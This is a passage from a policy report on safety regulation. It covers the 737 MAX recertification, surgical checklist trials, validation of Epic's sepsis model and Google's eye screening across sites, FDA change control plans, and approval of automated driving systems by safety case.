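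The authorities agreed on the main repair. FAA (2022) lists the problems it had to resolve, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. The new software compares both sensors, normally acts only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had originally worked hard to avoid because it would make the MAX more expensive for airlines.

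The FAA allowed flights to resume in November 2020. Canada and EASA waited until January 2021, and both let pilots disconnect a stick shaker giving a false warning, a step the FAA's procedures did not include. EASA also temporarily prohibited one kind of high-precision approach and got Boeing to agree to develop a further check on the sensor readings. China approved the design changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. In late 2022, the US Congress required Boeing to equip the MAX fleet with the extra sensor check and a way to silence false warnings. The separate reviews therefore led to improvements that the FAA did not initially require.

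### The new law, safety management and delegation

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes measures that address specific failures on the MAX. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with them.

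The act also required the FAA to mandate safety management systems for manufacturers, as JATR members had suggested. The FAA issued the rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers about three years to comply. The rule also requires manufacturers to let employees report problems confidentially. U.S. airlines had been required to have such a system since 2018, and offshore oil operators had faced a similar requirement for even longer.

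Boeing had already voluntarily adopted a safety management system when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. The next month, an expert review that Congress had ordered reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. In 2025, the NTSB found that Boeing's system had been inadequate and had lacked formal FAA oversight. The case shows that a firm can have a safety management system without knowing that its workers are leaving out bolts. The compulsory version could still work, since the FAA can enforce it.

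The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing but has limited what it delegates. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and it did the same for the larger 787 in 2022. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's general authority to approve work on its behalf for three years. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some of these aircraft, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. If the FAA records the defects each group finds, this arrangement could directly test whether Boeing's staff are as strict as FAA inspectors.

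## Hospitals: a surgical checklist and a sepsis model at new sites

Hospitals differ in their patients, staff, equipment and record-keeping, but they still adopt procedures and software developed and tested elsewhere. Researchers have closely studied two examples, a surgical checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008 and a program that warns American hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs start to fail.

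### Nineteen checks in three pauses

The WHO checklist is a fixed rule. It lists 19 things for a surgical team to confirm aloud, divided among three pauses.

Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, consent, the operation and its place on the body. They check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, is working. Just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient's identity and the operation again, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns. The team checks that the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour, if needed, and that the right scans are on display. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments and the label on any specimen, and the team discusses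 the patient's recovery.

Some of these items are easy to verify, such as whether the oximeter works, but others depend on people paying attention. An anaesthetist can say "no concerns" without having thought about it, and the form will look the same as if they had.

### The first eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 surgical patients before introducing the checklist and another 3,955 afterward. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

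| | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals in high-income countries | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% (not significant) |
| Four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries | 11.7% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The result stayed significant when the researchers left out any one hospital, so no single hospital produced it. Complications fell at all eight, but the fall was statistically significant at only three.

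The hospitals had extensive support in using the checklist. Each had a local leader, the backing of its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each hospital where its practice fell short, sent a training video, held a teleconference and visited in person. Local teams translated the checklist where necessary, adjusted it to fit their routines and trained the staff. They did this in one to four operating rooms per hospital.

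Even with this help, many patients did not receive every safety measure. Haynes and colleagues tracked six measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Better teamwork might account for some of the improvement in patients' health, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried out the introductions and briefings.

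The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had nationwide checklist programmes when the study came out, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* reports that the patient safety agency for England and Wales made the checklist compulsory in January 2009, the month the results appeared in print.

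### A hundred hospitals in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The study covered 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after, according to the systematic review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The combined total is about 28 times that of the eight-hospital study.

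After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Because death was rare, this means roughly between 20% fewer deaths and 3% more. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would still mean about 64 fewer deaths among 106,000 patients, so the study does not show that the checklist was useless, but it does rule out anything close to the halving of deaths in the first study. For complications, the interval ran from 0.90 to 1.03, which rules out a reduction of much more than 10%.

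*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, also found mixed results. One American study in the review covered 6,935 operations and found no significant change in deaths or in wound infections overall. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but this was the only significant change among nine outcomes, which makes it weaker evidence than if it had been the only outcome measured. None of the 13 studies in the review that reports the Ontario patient numbers was a randomised trial.

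Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a randomized trial of the surgical checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every surgical department starts without the checklist and a random draw decides the order in which departments adopt it. For most of the trial, some departments were using the checklist and others were not, so the researchers could separate its effect from hospital-wide changes. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

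### Why the results differ

The way researchers counted complications may matter more than Ontario's low starting risk in explaining why complications fell by only 1% there. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which might miss many of the milder infections that a checklist could prevent, while Haynes and colleagues trained people to look for complications. Ontario may also have had less room for improvement. Its death rate before the checklist was already below the 0.9% at the richer hospitals in the first study, and two of the four poorer hospitals in that study had not even used pulse oximeters routinely. But a low starting risk can't explain Ontario's result, because complications fell by 31% in the richer hospitals and by 42% in Norway.

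A more serious concern is that the eight-hospital study had no comparison group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching their results. The findings were the same whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but staff who know their hospital is in a study can be more careful even when nobody is observing them. The Norwegian trial avoids much of this problem and still found a large effect on complications, although it covered only two hospitals and the staff there also knew when they were using the checklist. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so a better design does not explain its weaker result. But it covered ordinary hospitals, whereas the first eight had agreed to take part in a project to improve surgery.

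Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, suggested in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams probably hadn't used the checklist properly. Hospitals had reported using it in nearly all operations, but a hospital that must publish its compliance rate has a reason to record the checklist as done even when it wasn't. Critics found the same compliance on paper in offshore safety cases. Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in English hospitals, where the checklist was compulsory. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of operations and the final pause in 9%.

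It is harder to show that incomplete use causes deaths. In a Dutch study of about 25,000 patients, van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that the odds of death after a fully completed checklist were less than half those before the hospital introduced it, while partial completion was not associated with lower odds. But teams have less time for checklists in emergencies, when patients are also more likely to die, so this must explain some of the apparent benefit of completing the checklist.

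Training and local adaptation probably matter as well. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them customise the checklist and coached staff in using it. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017) report that deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at these hospitals, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better run in other ways, so this comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect somewhat.

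Poor completion and weak training are the explanations that best fit the evidence. They are hard to separate because training is how a hospital gets people to use a checklist properly. Governments could easily copy the checklist's text, but the 2009 evidence was for the text combined with months of help, so a government that requires the checklist and then counts forms should expect smaller benefits. Inspectors could instead watch how teams behave, and researchers have developed a rating scale for this, but watching operations costs much more than collecting forms.

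### The sepsis model in Michigan

A checklist can fail because people do not follow it. Software applies the same formula every time, but the formula may suit one hospital's patients and records better than another's.

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, such as vital signs and test results, and converts the total into an estimate of risk. Every hospital got the same weights but could choose the score that triggered an alarm. Epic built the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

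In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known external test of the model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the test covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of the stays involving sepsis. The researchers measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

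At the alert threshold tested, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases. It raised an alarm for nearly one in five patients, but 12% of them had sepsis, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Much of this gap may have come from what the model was trained to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. His team used a definition closer to the one Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, uses to judge hospitals, and did not count alarms that came too late. When the researchers included scores from up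 to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

The Michigan result is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between hospitals than it first appears, because the researchers changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis. But it is strong evidence that the model gave little early warning, which was its purpose. A later study by Kamran and colleagues supports this, finding that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment started.

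A 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals provided better evidence about differences between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model tended to be less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common, which had a greater need for it.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system ran into a different problem in Thailand. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand had around 4.5 million diabetic patients and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. The system could in principle give results in under ten minutes. It had European approval, which also covered its use in Thailand.

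Researchers had first tested the system on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compares its grades with those of human graders on 25,326 pictures from the national screening programme. But all of these pictures were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show what would happen when a nurse took one that was too unclear to grade.

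For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in eleven clinics and interviewed them. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and it was harder to get a clear picture of the eye. The system rejected about a fifth of the pictures in the first six months. It also needed an internet connection, and slow uploads at some clinics made queues longer.

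It is safer for software to reject a blurred picture than to guess, and a rejection would not count as a mistake in a test of diagnostic accuracy. But nurses then had to retake the picture or refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses were annoyed because they could see that the eye in a rejected picture looked healthy. The researchers responded by having eye specialists review rejected pictures before the clinic referred anyone.

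The system itself seems to have worked for Thai patients. In a later study of 7,651 patients, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons including disease, poor images and weak eyesight. A clinic deciding whether to install the system would need to know its own rejection and referral rates as well as the accuracy figure.

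### The value of an alarm

A model with the same sensitivity and specificity at every hospital can still be much less useful in one than in another. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the model raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it raises none. Doctors who receive an alarm want to know the chance that the patient has the disease. This chance, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how common the disease is among a hospital's patients.

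Suppose a sepsis model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 7% of Hospital A's patients have sepsis. Of every 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis, and the model catches 42 of them. It also raises false alarms for 93 of the 930 patients without sepsis. So 42 of the 135 alarms, or 31%, are real.

Hospital B has sepsis in only 2% of its patients. The model catches 12 of the 20 cases and raises 98 false alarms among the other 980 patients. Only 12 of the 110 alarms are real, or 11%. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients with the disease, then

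positive predictive value = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

Staff at Hospital B have to respond to about nine alarms to find one case, compared with about three at Hospital A. The two hospitals have nearly the same number of false alarms, but Hospital B has far fewer real ones. If staff at Hospital B start to ignore the alarms, the model will help even fewer patients than its sensitivity suggests.

### The revised model at several hospitals

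Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better than the original at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alarm in each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

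| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarms that were real | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alarms were correct, because the model flagged a much smaller share of patients without sepsis there. If it had flagged those patients at Michigan's rate, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct. Hospitals can therefore differ both in how common a disease is and in how well the model detects it. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it during a long, complicated stay, as often happens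 at large specialist centres.

The scores in the table also suggest that hospitals should not copy each other's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even the 60% figure is too high, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, which the new version needs to give a reliable score in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42%.

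The model's measured performance still depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The same 198,494 encounters contained 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under a third, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A difference of that size between two hospitals' AUCs could come entirely from their definitions.

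In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training at three hospitals around Boston. When they judged each patient by the highest score, the usual method, the AUC was a respectable 0.86 and there were six false alarms for each real one. When they instead judged every score separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each real one.

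This second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and nobody knows in advance which will be the highest. But the time window affects the result, and Wong and colleagues got better figures, 0.75 to 0.85, when they judged individual scores over 12 hours. Local training might explain the difference, but so might differences between the hospitals or in the method. None of these studies compared locally trained and untrained copies of the model on the same patients.

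The studies also disagree about how to handle frequent alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alarms for a while after the first, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and silencing then blocks later alarms when they would be useful. A hospital that wants to silence repeat alarms should therefore test the silencing as well as the model.

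There is much less evidence on whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study that found a possible benefit. It compared outcomes before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to notice and record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alerts saved nobody.

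### Local validation and monitoring

Researchers in this field mostly recommend a process standard, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on it and keeps testing it afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that an editorial published with the 2021 study called for external testing before hospitals adopt such models widely, because a model that works well in one place or period may not work well in another.

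The Massachusetts study is a good example of how to do this. The team matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. They then ran it silently for almost six months, compared its scores with patients' outcomes, and checked whether its accuracy changed from week to week. They also calculated how many alarms staff would get at different thresholds.

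A single threshold may not suit every department, even within one hospital. In the Massachusetts study, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a 2026 study of a single hospital, found that 95% of measurements were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department but only 38% in intensive care. Rule-based scores became less accurate in departments where the signs they relied on were weaker, while machine-learning models varied less in accuracy. Some of the gap between 95% and 38% may come from differences in patient numbers, since an association must be stronger to reach statistical significance in a small department.

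All this is hard for a small hospital, which may have no data scientist and will certainly have few cases. The Massachusetts group included two critical access hospitals, an American category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months under the broadest definition and 19 under the narrowest. If a model's true sensitivity is 60%, a hospital needs about 92 cases to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92). One of these hospitals would need about ten months to collect that many under the broadest definition and more than four years under the narrowest, by which time Epic might well have changed the model. Collecting 250,000 encounters for local training would take such a hospital about 20 years, although fewer might be enough.

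Small hospitals could pool their data or, as these two did, join a larger group that does the work for them. The model's AUC at those two hospitals was 0.89, about the same as in the whole group. But pooling works best when the hospitals are alike, and it can hide a problem at one of them. A pooled study would also have difficulty detecting a problem like a badly lit room, which a local nurse would notice on the first day.

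Many hospitals do not test their predictive models on their own data. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that about 65% of the American hospitals they surveyed used such models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances and those in larger systems were more likely to run these checks. A legal duty to validate locally could therefore lead poorer hospitals to give up useful software or to buy a standard report from a consultant. It would be cheaper for vendors to supply the testing tools and for regulators to set a simple minimum, such as a silent trial and a count of false alarms.

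Evidence on whether local testing improves care is so far indirect. The 2026 studies show that hospitals differ enough for testing to reveal something important, such as the right threshold, but they do not compare patients at hospitals that did and did not test the model.

### Changes approved in advance

Local testing creates a problem for regulators, because a hospital or vendor that finds a fault will want to change the software. The FDA traditionally reviewed each medical device in a fixed form and required a new application for significant changes. That rule makes sense for a hip implant, but software can be improved several times a year, and a known fault can stay in use while the FDA reviews the fix.

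The FDA can approve certain future changes to a device when it authorises the device, under a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan, but any other significant change still needs one.

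Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system expects clinics to buy a new type of camera. Its plan might allow it to retrain the system on pictures from that camera, test it on patients whose pictures were not used in training, and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 90% and the system rejects no more than 5% of pictures. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. The plan combines a process standard with required results, and the regulator has to accept it first, as with an offshore safety case. The guidance also allows plans under which a device changes differently at different sites, which could include retraining on a hospital's own patients.

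The manufacturer pays for the plan, which should help small hospitals. But these hospitals would still have to check whether an update has changed the number of alarms or the best threshold. The manufacturer may also have tested the update mostly at large hospitals, because they have more data. A small hospital would benefit more from a plan that requires tests at similar hospitals, clear notice of each update, and a way to return to the old version.

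The plans also cover only devices that go through the FDA. Hospitals adopted Epic's original sepsis model without any FDA authorisation, and the agency first made clear in its 2022 guidance that it regarded software giving sepsis alarms as a medical device. The FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool, made by Prenosis, in 2024. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original model as of August 2025, almost three years after the new version became available.

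There is little published evidence yet on how devices perform after changes made under these plans. In 2020 the FDA authorised a program that guides heart ultrasound scans, with an early plan of this kind, so the approach can work for at least some products. To find out whether these plans make software safer at new sites, researchers would need manufacturers to publish accuracy and false alarm rates from the same hospitals before and after each update.

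## Automated driving: fixed vehicle tests and approval by safety case

Car safety is probably the best evidence for detailed, uniform standards. Since the 1960s, the United States has required particular equipment and set laboratory tests for brakes, seat belts and much else, and the resulting improvements appear to have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. But these tests assess only the vehicle, on the assumption that a licensed human will drive it. Software now does some of the driving, so regulators also need to judge its decisions. In 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules for automated driving that rely mainly on safety cases.

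### American vehicle standards

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Some are fixed rules, such as the requirement to fit seat belts. Many others are result standards with a precisely described test. Under one, the chest of a dummy the size of an average man may compress by no more than 63 mm when the car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 mph.

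In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA buys some of them to test, and it can order a recall. The European Union instead uses type approval, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it.

Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, estimated for NHTSA that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of these, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that 31 types of technology reduced the likelihood of death.

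Kahane began with actual deaths and calculated how many more people would have died in cars without the technologies. If seat belts reduce the risk of death by 45% and 55 people die wearing them, about 100 would have died without them, so the belts saved 45. The model repeats this calculation for one technology after another, using NHTSA's earlier estimates of each one's effectiveness. The national database of fatal crashes begins in 1975, so the figures for 1960 to 1974 are extrapolations.

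The estimate measures the effect of safety technologies rather than of the standards themselves, and it includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before the standards required it. Seat belts also protect only people who wear them, and belt use had reached 86% by 2012 largely because states passed laws requiring it. The agency that wrote the standards also produced the estimate, as with the early figures on HACCP and food poisoning.

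The evidence is still much better than for HACCP or offshore safety cases. Fatal crashes are common, and researchers can compare belted and unbelted people in the same car, which removes most other differences between crashes. Even if the true total were half of Kahane's estimate, it would be a major success for standards that apply the same tests to every car.

### A car with good brakes can still drive badly

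In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee in the driver's seat was looking at her phone.

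The car's brakes could have stopped it in time. It was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away when it detected her. The federal braking standard requires a car to stop from 62 mph (100 km/h) within 70 metres. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a car that only just passes would stop from 44 mph in about 35 metres. The software had about three times that distance but did not brake in time.

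More tests on a track would help, but they can't cover every traffic situation. If situations varied in only ten respects, such as the light, the rain and the speed of the car behind, and each had five possible values, there would be almost 10 million combinations. The right decision also depends on what other people do next, which may depend on what the car does.

American law makes it hard to replace these tests with something broader. Congress requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and in 1972 a court sent back part of a crash standard because NHTSA had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with the UN approach, under which manufacturers argue that their system is free from "unreasonable risk". An American court might well find that phrase too imprecise. The existing standards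 also assume a human driver in places, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed 81 of them to determine how they apply to unconventional vehicles, particularly automated ones.

### How approval by safety case works

The UN rules cover systems that do all the driving under certain conditions. In Level 3 systems, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4 and above, the system has to reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.

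The manufacturer first states the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Sidley lists geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A robotaxi company might choose central Phoenix, on roads with limits up to 45 mph, in any weather except heavy rain and dust storms. The system must also detect when it is about to leave this domain, because a storm can arrive mid-trip.

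The manufacturer then writes a safety case for that domain, much like the ones used offshore. It might claim that the car responds safely to pedestrians at night, argue that the car detects them early enough to stop, and support this with measurements of how far away it detects people in dark clothing. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules do not express this standard as a maximum crash rate, so the authority has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

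The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover millions of situations cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage. But a simulated pedestrian may behave more predictably than a real one, so the manufacturer must show that the simulator's results are credible, for instance by repeating some of the simulated tests on a track. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

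The manufacturer also needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with internal and independent audits. Once the vehicles are on the road, it must monitor them, record safety data and report serious events. These duties matter more than for an ordinary car because a software update can change how the whole fleet drives overnight.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from a site that tracks vehicle rules, includes the forum's meeting reports. In March 2026, Japan's representative said that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Some requirements are close to principles. One provides that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but does not specify how long the vehicle should wait at a busy junction.

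### What the UN forum adopted in 2026

The forum adopted two documents in June 2026, with similar technical content but different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, which includes the EU, Japan and South Korea | 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Vote needed | Qualified majority | Consensus |
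| Status in early October 2026 | Waiting for objections | Established |
| Effect | Binds each party that does not opt out, and approvals count in the other countries applying it | Each party decides whether to put it into national law |

The United Nations' formal notice of Regulation No. 185 (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than one-fifth of the countries object. The treaty has 60 parties, according to the United Nations, so 13 would have to object. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound.

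The forum's committee also adopted 92 amendments to adapt older vehicle regulations to automated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). In the EU, a UN regulation takes effect in national practice after it is published in the Official Journal (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2026).

The global technical regulation leaves more to each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each party is expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of the regulation, and must give the forum its reason in writing if it decides that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

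Even where a foreign approval is valid, countries still write their own traffic laws, decide who is liable for a crash and license taxi services. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

### The United States, Britain and China

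The United States has no binding federal safety rule for automated driving specifically. Companies can deploy a vehicle that meets the ordinary standards if the state allows it. State rules vary widely; California, for example, requires separate permits for testing and for carrying passengers. NHTSA can investigate defects and require companies to report crashes. In 2026, it asked to renew its reporting programme with fewer requirements, saying this would reduce the burden and focus on critical information. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The public can comment until July 2027. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would replace some state rules with a federal framework.

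Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Ministers must publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company has to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information. A person in the driver's seat cannot normally be prosecuted for the system's driving while it is switched on, but may have to take over when asked. The government planned to bring the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027 and allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, so a city can refuse one that the national government considers safe.

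China has moved furthest towards compulsory national rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published on 30 July 2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told the UN forum that the national rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions to suit the Chinese system.

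Chinese officials had already issued narrow permits in December 2025, allowing one Level 3 car to drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and another on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Each approval applied only within the car's operating domain, which is a good way to limit how far the evidence is extrapolated.

### Taking a driving system to a new city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has taken its driving system to more cities than any other American operator. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by early 2026 it was also carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It has announced plans for many more cities, including London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left.

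Some of its evidence should transfer well. A car that stops for a child in Phoenix will probably stop for one in Atlanta, and a test of a sensor's range doesn't depend on the city. Evidence that depends on traffic laws or driving habits may not transfer, because both vary by place. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States, but not in most of New York City. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting to turn left often go as soon as the light turns green, before the oncoming traffic, and even a car that follows the law exactly has to expect this.

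In a new city, Waymo usually begins with human drivers, who help to map the streets. The software then drives with a trained employee at the wheel, while Waymo compares its performance with that in cities where it already operates and fixes any problems. Next, employees ride without a driver, and then the public does. This process resembles the silent trials that some hospitals ran before using Epic's sepsis model, except that the car has to act on its decisions so that Waymo can see how other drivers react.

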